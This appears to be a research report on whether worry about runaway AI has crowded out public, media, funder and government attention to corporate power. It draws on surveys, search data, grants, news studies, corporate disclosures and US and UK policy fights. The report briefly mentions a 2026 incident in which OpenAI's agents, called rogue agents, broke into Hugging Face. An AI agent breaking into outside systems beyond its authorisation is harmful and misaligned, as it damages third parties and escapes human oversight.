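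A reader who looks only at the charts could mistake this for a large gain in support for regulation. Near the end of Stone's report, a chart labelled as showing the importance of "strong laws to regulate AI" has the American wording raising net support among Alarmed Populists by 33 points. The percentages match his earlier figures for the question about AI capabilities, so one of the labels must be wrong. The chart also shows Market Optimists, the group keenest on business, caring far more about strong laws than Alarmed Populists do, which contradicts the rest of the survey. The answers make much better sense as opinions about building British AI.

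If so, resentment of American companies made people keener on a British competitor. Such a competitor might reduce the power of OpenAI or Google over Britain, but someone worried about safety could see it as another entrant in the AI race. Even a fully successful message about power can lead people to support a remedy that has nothing to do with safety.

Stone also asked some questions twice, the second time after respondents had seen material about how favourably people view AI companies. Support for government powers to investigate and halt risky systems led support for trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily by 57 points the first time and 62 the second. In all six groups, more people also thought it important for a person to oversee decisions that affect others. Both changes go against the reverse claim, since people were more interested in control after thinking about the companies.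 But every respondent saw the material, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused the changes or whether half an hour of questions about AI would make anyone more cautious.

### How a message about runaway AI compared

Stone's respondents also listened to recordings of five messages, in random order, and rated how persuasive each one was from 0 to 100.

| Message | What it asks for | Average rating |
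|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before companies train AI on people's work | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 72.2 |
| Runaway risks | Safeguards now, to keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | Flexible rules that favour innovation | 67.1 |

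When respondents had time to think, they rated a message about runaway risks almost as highly as one about corporate greed. The runaway message scored 70.4, only 1.8 points less than the workers message, which accuses global corporations of replacing British workers and pocketing the profits. Alarmed Populists gave the runaway message 77. It did worse on the dial that respondents moved as they listened. After ten seconds it stood at 53.9, while the other four messages were all above 61, and it also had the lowest score when the recording finished. These dial scores give some support to Stone's description of it as "the argument people do not engage with".

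These are ratings of persuasiveness, and people are not always good judges of what persuades them. Stone didn't compare the opinions of people who had heard a message with those of people who hadn't. A listener might rate the copyright message 90 because she already agreed with it, and the runaway message 60 because it unsettled her.

The random order allows a rough test of the reverse claim, that talk of corporate greed makes people discount safety warnings. Some people heard the attack on global corporations before the warning about runaway AI, and others heard it afterwards. If the claim is right, the first group should have found the warning less persuasive. The comparison would have to allow for boredom, since listeners may give lower ratings to whatever comes last. It also would not test the effect of messages that call safety warnings a ploy, because none of the five does. The data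 already exist, so the comparison would take very little work.

Stone held five focus groups in April 2026, and in one of them three participants rejected the idea of losing control of AI. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss before the year 2000. Freya said that people could always pull out the plug, and Dionne thought it silly that anyone would become a prisoner of AI. All three found the danger far-fetched, but in the remarks Stone quotes, none of them links that doubt to corporate power by saying, for example, that companies are exaggerating to sell a product.

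Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would be useful to know whether Freya still thinks somebody can just pull the plug. In small focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026, conservatives were unmoved when company heads warned them about AI, but a real incident persuaded people. This suggests that an event like the break-in can persuade people when warnings don't. It also fits the idea that people discount warnings from executives without discounting the danger itself, though a few focus groups can't show how common that is.

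### When campaigners take the advice

Stone believes that blaming the powerful helps people act on their fear of AI. In the focus-group transcripts, he traced 282 chains of reasoning from the things people mentioned to the values they thought were at stake. Participants who thought government action was still possible tended to talk about the rich and powerful and about industry writing the rules. Those who had given up tended to talk about AI itself, machines outrunning people, and dread. He concludes that campaigners should name a culprit before they describe a harm, and should never present AI as the actor.

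If Stone is right, messages about corporate power would help safety rules by leading people who feel dread in private to make public demands. The evidence for this is thin. Stone classified the 48 participants himself, and he counted only 13 as ready to act and nine as resigned. The other 26 were a mixture. Causation may also run the other way, with people who feel helpless in general being drawn to stories about unstoppable machines. If so, giving them a billionaire to blame might not make them more hopeful.

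The advice to campaigners could matter even if it doesn't change how readers think. Stone warns them not to get drawn into arguments about what AI can do, and says the fossil fuel industry kept climate advocates busy with disputes over the science in the same way. FrameWorks tells them not to lead with AI as an unstoppable force. An organisation that follows this advice will put the higher-rated message on every leaflet and drop the other, even if their ratings differ by only two points. If ten organisations do the same, the public will hear much less about loss of control, even if hearing about corporate power doesn't make any reader less worried about it. Experiments on readers wouldn't detect this effect, because it comes from what campaigners choose to publish.

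For a while, messages about corporate power might increase support for safety rules. In all six of Stone's groups, approval rose by 11 to 18 points as the recording about an independent regulator reached the powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. Those powers are safety rules, and they gained approval without a story about machines escaping. But a regulator created by voters who were thinking of copyright and jobs will be under pressure to deliver on those issues. Its staff could spend their first years on training data with full public support.

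Campaigners may be able to criticize corporate power and warn about losing control of AI in the same message. Stone found that the best messages named someone responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. In 2025 it was hard to include the first two in a warning about runaway AI, and the one he tested was rather abstract. The Hugging Face break-in provides both. In a message about the break-in, campaigners could blame OpenAI by name, warn that AI agents can get out of hand and call for independent testing. Researchers could test it against the copyright message, then ask listeners which they preferred and how worried they are about losing control.

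## Did news coverage, public interest or funding shift from one concern to the other?

Researchers have examined records of what people looked up, what editors published and whom foundations funded after the extinction warnings of 2023. Message tests can't show this, because they only measure how people respond to a few paragraphs that a researcher chose. In the records, interest in present harms doesn't seem to have collapsed, but few of the researchers counted corporate power separately.

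### Searches after the 2023 warnings

In December 2023, an AI governance researcher posted a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about existential risk. He had seen many people assert or deny the distraction argument, but hardly anyone check it. He disclosed that he was closer to the safety side than to its critics, and said he was not speaking for his employer.

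He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards. Interest in existential risk rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. He looked at whether this reduced searches for 14 other topics: four issues, five well-known critics and five organisations. His model made these assumptions:

- Interest in AI as a whole affects interest in existential risk and interest in each topic.
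- Interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the topic.
- The other influences on each series are unrelated to one another.

If all this is true, the model can separate the effect of existential-risk interest from the effect of general excitement about AI. The table gives eight of the results in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move a topic from its median level to about the 62nd percentile. The last column compares the period after the warnings with the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings.

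| Search topic | Effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
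| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

The intervals for the other six topics all include zero. Of the 14 effects, then, ten are indistinguishable from zero, two are gains and two are losses. The author mentions copyright as the only topic with a possible loss, but the interval for "AI ethics" also lies just below zero. He adds that "copyright" is a fairly uninformative search term because it covers far more than AI.

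Searches for 11 of the 14 topics rose after the warnings, with copyright and AI ethics among the largest increases. This is good evidence that interest in these topics didn't collapse. But searches might have risen further without the warnings, so the warnings could still have drawn some attention away.

None of the 14 topics is corporate power. The closest are the AI Now Institute and Whittaker, both critics of the companies' power. The estimated effect on both is close to zero, but people can worry about monopolies without searching for either name.

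Bender's gain makes sense if the warnings gave critics something to answer. She had co-written the DAIR Institute's reply to the pause letter, so anyone following the dispute had a reason to look her up. New readers may have found her through the safety debate, which she thinks is a distraction.

### How the model could hide a loss

The author called this weak evidence and said his causal model was not accurate, since it probably leaves out other influences. The main difficulty is that overall interest in AI drives every series. He tried to adjust for this interest, but nobody can observe it directly, and an imperfect measure can make a loss look like a gain.

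Let *G* be people's real interest in AI, and suppose that

- interest in existential risk is *X* = *G* + *U*
- interest in corporate power is *Y* = *G* − 0.2*X* + *E*

where *U* and *E* are unrelated influences. Existential risk really does displace corporate power here, with an effect of −0.2. The researcher can't see *G*, only a search series for "AI" that equals *G* + *M*, where *M* is error. If *G*, *U*, *E* and *M* are independent and equally variable, the best guess at *G* adds a third of *X* to a third of the search series. A regression therefore credits *X* with a third of the effect of *G*, on top of its own effect:

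1/3 − 0.2 ≈ +0.13

The researcher would report a small gain. A better measure of general interest would reduce the error, and other omitted influences could push the estimates down instead. So the positive estimates in the table don't establish that the warnings helped anyone, and where the estimates are near zero, the true effect could be a modest loss.

The results also can't be added together, because each topic has its own standard deviation. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations for copyright might represent far more searches than a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a small campaigning organisation.

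The study's data end in late 2023 and cover only the first few months of a dispute that has lasted for years. Google still publishes search data, so someone could run the same model through the summer of 2026 and add terms such as "AI monopoly".

### Followers and grants

The same author counted how many Twitter followers prominent critics gained. Their follower growth didn't slow during or after spring 2023, and seems to have sped up. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, who writes about exaggerated claims about AI, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time.

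This fits the idea that a public quarrel brings attention to both sides. But in 2023 almost anyone with something to say about AI could gain followers. People also seldom unfollow accounts, so follower counts would keep rising even if readers had started to skip the posts.

On funding, the author listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the DAIR Institute. Both foundations are major supporters of work on AI's present harms.

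| Funder and recipient | Earlier grants | 2023 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21m (2019), $0.20m (2020), $0.57m over five years (2021) | $1.33m over three years |
| Ford, AI for the People | $0.30m (2021) | None listed |
| Ford, DAIR Institute | $1.00m over three years (2021) | $1.10m over two years |
| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50m over two years |
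| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20m over two years (2021) | $0.35m over two years |
| MacArthur, DAIR Institute | $1.00m over two years (2021) | None listed |

The Algorithmic Justice League received much more grant money in 2023 than before, but the organisations' combined grants barely grew, from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. The author claimed only that these organisations didn't seem to find it harder to raise money, and the table supports that.

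The 2023 grants can't show much about whether funding shifted, because grants follow attention with a delay. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, less than three months after the extinction statement, and a foundation can take longer than that to consider an application. The author didn't know which month MacArthur made its grants, and admitted that they might have come before the warnings. If the 2023 debate had made a foundation lose interest in present harms, the change would probably have appeared in its 2024 or 2025 grants.

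He also noted that ten American philanthropies announced on 1 November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable. The announcement is hard to reconcile with a general shift of funding to existential risk, but the philanthropies might have promised more if nobody had been talking about extinction. The table doesn't list grants for AI safety, so it can't show whether the same donors were funding safety organisations. It also doesn't separate work on corporate power from work on bias.

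### What researchers count in the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared articles from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that language about danger and risk took up a larger share after the release. In a sample of sentences they read, danger increasingly meant a risk that came from AI, and less often a problem that AI might solve. But a sentence about danger can concern a runaway system or a monopoly, so the increase could reflect more attention to either safety or corporate power.

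Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, which covers the release of the pause letter. They found that the headlines gave a complex and sometimes paradoxical picture of AI. Five months is too short to show one concern replacing another, especially since the extinction statement appeared on the second-to-last day of that period.

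A larger count suggests that existential risk never made up much of news coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. Societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception appeared in 50.6 percent of these 16,312 articles, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent, or about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all those gathered.

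Even with a small share of attention, existential risk could have displaced much of the attention to corporate power, because corporate power's share was small too. Before using the model, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm by hand, putting 38 under existential risks and 22 under "Structure/Power". If all 38 had replaced descriptions of power, the power category would have lost almost two-thirds of the 60 it would otherwise have had. Nothing suggests that the loss was anywhere near that large, but existential risk's small share doesn't rule it out.

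Allaham and colleagues then dropped "Structure/Power" from their results because the model had recognised only about six of the 22 examples, so they could not trust it to count the rest. Articles about corporate power may be hard to count because they can describe a merger, a lobbying campaign or a contract without using the word "power", whereas articles about discrimination usually say that somebody suffered it.

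Their second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covered six countries and used categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers compiled from earlier lists. The repository has an entry for the centralisation of power, but the researchers report results only for its seven broad headings. One of these, "Socioeconomic and environmental", groups centralised power with unemployment, carbon emissions and the devaluation of art. It also includes companies racing to release AI at the expense of safety, which many people would call a safety problem. This heading covered 37 percent of the American articles that described harm, but a change in that figure would be weak evidence about coverage of either concern.

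The heading for failures of AI systems has a similar problem. It includes left-wing American outlets' complaints that chatbots were unreliable and right-wing outlets' stories about extinction and losing control of civilisation. If a newspaper switched from unreliable chatbots to extinction, the count under this heading would stay the same.

More recent research hasn't filled the gap. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to state the moral of 8,924 news articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024. North American stories had morals about risk, scepticism and bias more often than stories in China, India and the Middle East did. They also more often had morals about exploitation and greed, which sound like criticism of companies. Piper and Pearman then group morals into caution and innovation, so corporate power has no category of its own.

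They also found that much of this caution reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. The region's stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to have a cautionary moral, but only 5.0 points more likely after an adjustment for negative tone. Its articles about AI were less negative than its articles about other subjects. Someone who finds that newspapers have become harsher about AI companies should therefore check whether their other coverage has become harsher too.

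Other researchers have divided up the debate without giving corporate power its own category. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and tweets and interviewed AI professionals. They describe three main arguments, about how people build AI, whether it has a mind, and whether to slow it down. They cite a study by Gilardi, the co-author of the distraction experiments, that sorts AI news into existential risk, enthusiasm for acceleration, immediate risks to society and a balance of risks. In that scheme, a story about a monopoly would presumably count as an immediate risk, along with stories about biased software.

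### Other reasons for thin coverage of corporate power

Journalists may have neglected corporate power for reasons unrelated to safety. A review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage of AI had grown substantially and was mostly favourable and focused on economics. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that stories about products dominated, especially in the technology press, and that companies got little scrutiny. It attributes this to a shortage of expert reporters and the companies' heavy spending on public relations.

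A reporter who spends the week on product launches has little time to cover either corporate power or extinction risk. If that is the usual reason for missing stories about corporate power, fewer stories about extinction would mostly lead to more coverage of product launches. Complaints about missing scrutiny continued in 2026, when *The AI stories we tell*, an account of a Reuters Institute event held that March, warned of blind spots in coverage that leave powerful actors unchecked.

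American coverage may have become less flattering. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading dailies, found that coverage was generally cautious and stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. Stories were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. These findings count against the idea that the press is preoccupied with extinction, and give some support to the complaint that company insiders influence how journalists present AI.

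### The summer of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay brought safety a lot of attention in about two months, so the summer of 2026 should be a better test than the spring of 2023. But the large content analyses stop in September or October 2024, and there does not yet seem to be a published count of stories from the summer, or a poll that asked the same questions before and after it. Stone's British survey could provide a baseline, since he finished it in December 2025.

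Coverage of both concerns probably rose. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites research showing that news about generative AI jumps when there is a breakthrough or a policy debate, and there were many of both that summer. Individual articles suggest that the two concerns merged more than safety displaced corporate power. The Los Angeles Times combined them in its report on the rogue agents, and Jasmine Sun had the impression that they had merged on the American left.

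The safety debate added some stories about corporate power that would not otherwise have existed. Without Amodei's essay, critics would have had no antitrust waiver to object to, and there would probably have been no lawsuit over the supposed pact between the companies.

Articles about the dispute between the two concerns are bound to mention both, so they are a poor sample of the news. They also wouldn't show whether an editor had dropped an investigation into a data-centre lease to make room for a story about rogue AI agents.

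The merger may also have narrowed what "corporate power" means in the news. In most of these stories, it means who supervises the leading companies and whether they may make agreements with one another. Who owns AI, who pays for its electricity and who loses wages to it are different questions, and Truthout complained that both of the summer's open letters ignored ownership. Stories about corporate power could therefore have become more common while coverage of ownership, electricity costs and wages fell, so a useful count would have to separate these topics.

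### What the largest companies admit

If companies were talking about safety to avoid discussing their own power, their public documents might show it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents from 200 companies, the 100 largest in the world by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They recorded whether each company acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. A language model did the first sorting, and people checked every classification.

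| Risk | 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Misaligned AI | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Centralisation of power | 0% | 0.0% |

None of the 200 companies acknowledged that AI could centralise power. Only two of the 100 largest acknowledged misaligned AI, and both are among the 13 that develop general-purpose models. That is 15 percent of those developers, compared with the 85 percent (11 of 13) that acknowledged discrimination.

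Companies hardly mention either loss of control or their own power, so these figures don't look like a strategy of using one danger to distract from the other. Companies are more willing to mention misuse, which is also an AI safety concern, but a bank can acknowledge AI-assisted hacking simply because it expects to be a victim. A company also has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its power, whether or not anyone is discussing safety, because a competition regulator might read the document.

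The figures show that present harms are a poor proxy for corporate power. Anyone who counted only discrimination would conclude that many large companies were acknowledging what critics say about them. Yet in a related survey, 272 experts on AI risk ranked the centralisation of power among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. Across all the risks, the experts' severity ratings were not clearly related to how often companies acknowledged them (a correlation of −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28).

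Saeri and colleagues collected documents only once, in January and February 2026, before the break-in, so they can't show whether attention moved from one risk to another. They also note that acknowledging a risk is not the same as managing it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. Some of the companies in the sample help fund the MIT group behind it, though the researchers say no funder influenced the results.

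The most important omissions are OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed and so had no market value to rank. Critics accuse these two companies more than any others of using safety as a distraction, and both talk about misalignment far more than a typical bank or oil company does. Saeri and colleagues' method would also work on the two companies' published documents, and would show whether they discuss the power they would have if they kept control of AI as well as the risk of losing it.

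## Have governments traded one concern for the other?

Governments leave clearer records of their priorities than newspapers do, because officials publish agendas and lawmakers vote in public. If attention to safety displaced attention to corporate power anywhere, a likely place was the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

### What the Bletchley summit left out

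Before the summit, the UK government explained its choice of subjects in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event. It chose two kinds of risk from the most advanced models: misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological attack, and loss of control. It said it did not want to play down misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought other forums could deal with these better, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and Britain's own work on AI regulation.

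Neither list included corporate power. The government indicated where it meant to discuss biased software, but not where it would discuss the small number of companies building advanced AI.

On the summit's first day, participants met in eight roundtables. Four covered risks, and three of them dealt with safety: misuse, sudden leaps in what models can do, and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, such as election disruption and global inequality. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that group borrowed the safety side's vocabulary and called known AI risks an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

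Members of a roundtable on what scientists should do warned of the concentration of power that people had seen with the internet. They also wanted companies to carry the burden of proving their models safe, and models to have off switches that nobody can remove. The group on loss of control thought it might be right to restrict or even pause some development, and the group on company policies said that such policies did not replace regulation. So safety took up most of the discussion of risks, but the people discussing it made several demands that the companies had reason to dislike.

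Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories listed in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* include trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a closed-door event, in a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, and complained of speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations" that now wanted to shape the rules.

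The letter contains two complaints, one about the subject and one about the guest list, and a different subject would not have resolved the second. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group objected both to the focus on "apocalyptic risks" and to letting businesses that profit from AI set the country's agenda.

Whether the summit displaced attention from corporate power depends on what the government would have done without it. The government called the summit because of the risks from advanced models, so without that concern there might have been no summit at which to discuss corporate power. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, also published a review of the market for AI models that year. But a prime minister can host few meetings on this scale, and Sunak used this one to discuss safety.

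### A committee that accepted the distraction argument

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the distraction argument in its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), writing that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee had heard from 41 expert witnesses, and thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

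They still wanted the government to act on safety, asking for mandatory tests of high-risk models and calling it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. They distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which they defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions in financial damage. They thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years, but were troubled that nobody had agreed on the warning signs.

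The committee wanted action on corporate power as well. It told the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and to protect both the responsible department and the new AI Safety Institute from regulatory capture. It wanted a quick review of the security risks of open models, along with rules that would not stifle competition.

The committee believed that fear of extinction could distract policymakers, but it still recommended more work on both safety and corporate power. It also wanted some of the attention no longer spent on extinction to go towards helping British industry, through more computing power, better skills and support for university spin-outs. The unions that had protested about Bletchley had different aims. The distraction argument doesn't determine whether a minister who stops worrying about extinction may turn to copyright, workers' rights or helping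 domestic firms catch up.

Mandatory tests would need a law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists the delay of Britain's AI bill as an example of governments holding back regulation.

### An American order and a European code

On the day of the open letter to Sunak, President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The order set reporting requirements for the largest models and also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. It directed agencies to promote competition in AI and to address the risk that a few firms would control the resources AI depends on.

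An executive order can cover more than a two-day summit because the president can give each problem to a different agency. The officials who enforce fair-lending rules don't also test whether models can help people make weapons. This division makes a direct trade between the two concerns less likely, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since an agency with a deadline and a budget will probably do more than one the president merely encourages to act.

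*The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as something that both the ethics and safety camps had supported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its provisions on advanced models, bias and competition at the same time.

The European Union may be a better example of such a trade. Its AI Act led to a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues report that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code must still assess the risks of loss of control and of help with biological weapons. The code therefore kept stronger requirements for severe risks than for some present harms.

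Birhane and colleagues treat this as an example of industry influence because companies helped draft the code. But the code might look the same if the drafters had thought catastrophic risks mattered most. Comparing the drafts with what each company and safety group asked for could help distinguish these explanations. Even a clear answer would concern present harms more than corporate power.

### The vote on state AI laws

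In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives put a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened state laws on both safety and bias, so both camps had reason to oppose it.

Encode, a group founded by young activists, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group in Washington, campaign for safety rules on advanced AI, among other causes. They led a letter to senators with the Young People's Alliance and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. They also helped organise a letter from state lawmakers of both parties, as described in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

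Critics of large technology companies also opposed the clause. Demand Progress, whose stated mission includes contesting "concentrated corporate power", brought together more than 140 organisations against it, including the Alphabet Workers Union (Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, signed a separate letter from more than 50 civil rights organisations, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

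Some of these opponents cited both kinds of danger. The Demand Progress letter, as quoted by EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed it, warned of both discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks". Others gave separate reasons. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode mentioned "rapidly emerging risks from AI", while the Teamsters union objected to special treatment for "a select few".

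The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause. The clause had been the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that after a compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the clause's main champion, voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the wider budget bill. The two camps were also part of a much bigger coalition against the clause. It included Republican governors and attorneys general, who could want to keep their states' powers without having any view on AI.

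The campaign is good evidence that people who disagree about AI's worst danger can defend the same laws. But blocking a ban is much easier than writing a new law together. To oppose the ban, nobody had to decide whether a state's next inspector should look for biased software or for models that evade supervision, or whether developers should be free to publish their weights.

The leading arguments were about specific harms to people rather than extinction or monopoly. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic senator who co-sponsored the amendment, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). In their letter, Common Sense Media and the two safety groups asked senators to protect families, children and creators. In another letter, Encode and its partners mentioned AI systems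 that recommend videos about eating disorders and self-harm.

Safety groups may therefore have joined the coalition partly by talking less about their most serious worry. The messaging advice that Stone and FrameWorks give campaigners would have a similar effect, though there is no sign that it caused this. The groups may simply have judged their audience well. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites American research that found state legislators very responsive to public opinion, and most voters have probably seen a deepfake. None of this shows how a legislator would react to a choice between a warning about runaway AI and a warning about monopoly, because the campaign never presented that choice.

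### What the measures of 2026 are for

Supporters of federal pre-emption, which lets national rules override state ones, tried again in November 2025 by proposing to add a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)), and Congress left the ban out. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

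The measures below come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast profiles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, and from Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

| Measure | What it does or would do | Main aim | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's new AI law | Replaces the state's 2024 act with rules based on notice | Present harms | Signed in May |
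| Connecticut's SB 5 | Adds safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people | Present harms | Signed |
| Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah | Makes companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | AI safety | Withdrawn, but due to return |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress | Covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers of the largest models | AI safety | Introduced in July |
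| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Treats laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | Fewer state rules | Proposed in July |

None of the five is mainly about who owns AI, how much of the market a company may hold or what it may spend on politics, so the group had no limits of that kind for safety measures to replace. But a company that has to publish its safety protocols, admit auditors and report incidents is a little more accountable, so safety rules can reduce one part of corporate power even if companies' wealth and market share stay the same.

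Colorado's case shows that a state can cut back a law on present harms without any pressure from safety advocates. The 2024 act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court, and the state rewrote it before any judge ruled. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

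Congress could use pre-emption to make such a trade, giving safety advocates a national law on advanced models in exchange for freeing companies from state laws on everything else. In June 2026, more than 130 groups opposed an earlier bill from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The groups, quoted in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), warned that the bill would freeze the states' work on AI for three years.

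The FRONTIER Act is narrower, applying only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from giving these developers new duties in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state protections for children, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. The Act therefore threatens state safety rules more than state rules on bias or monopoly. In November, Trahan proposed to let states keep stricter laws even in those three areas, although she had not released the full text.

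Fiefia, a Republican legislator, suggested in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Safety and present harms would then compete less for legislators' time, since they would mostly go to different legislatures. The split would not obviously help with corporate power, which fits neither category.

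Binding rules on AI companies are rarer than this dispute suggests. A survey cited in Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* found 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. In 2025, state legislators introduced 1,136 AI bills, of which 136 became law and 26 of those regulated private business. Legislators are not ignoring AI, but few of their bills pass. Many bills in any field fail for ordinary reasons, though opponents may also be effective at blocking these.

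### Did lobbying crowd out both?

The Transformer article, whose author counts himself as part of the safety community, argued that the quarrel between safety and ethics had hidden technology companies' campaign against regulation of any kind. It cited a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation, which found that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. The article counted 30 lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. Safety groups were also increasing their spending on lobbying, but they still spent far less than the companies.

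These figures measure effort, which doesn't always succeed. A trade association appeared to have killed an AI bill in Connecticut in 2024, according to the same article. Two years later, the governor signed SB 5 even though another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked him to veto it. Microsoft and Meta lost badly in the Senate vote on state laws. But companies may win more often in unreported meetings than in public votes.

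Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies shape or escape regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing laws, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

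They also sorted the arguments people used to justify this influence into 11 types. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent, appeals to competitiveness in 12 percent, and complaints about unclear or inconsistent rules in 7 percent. The industry has since made this last complaint central to its case for pre-emption.

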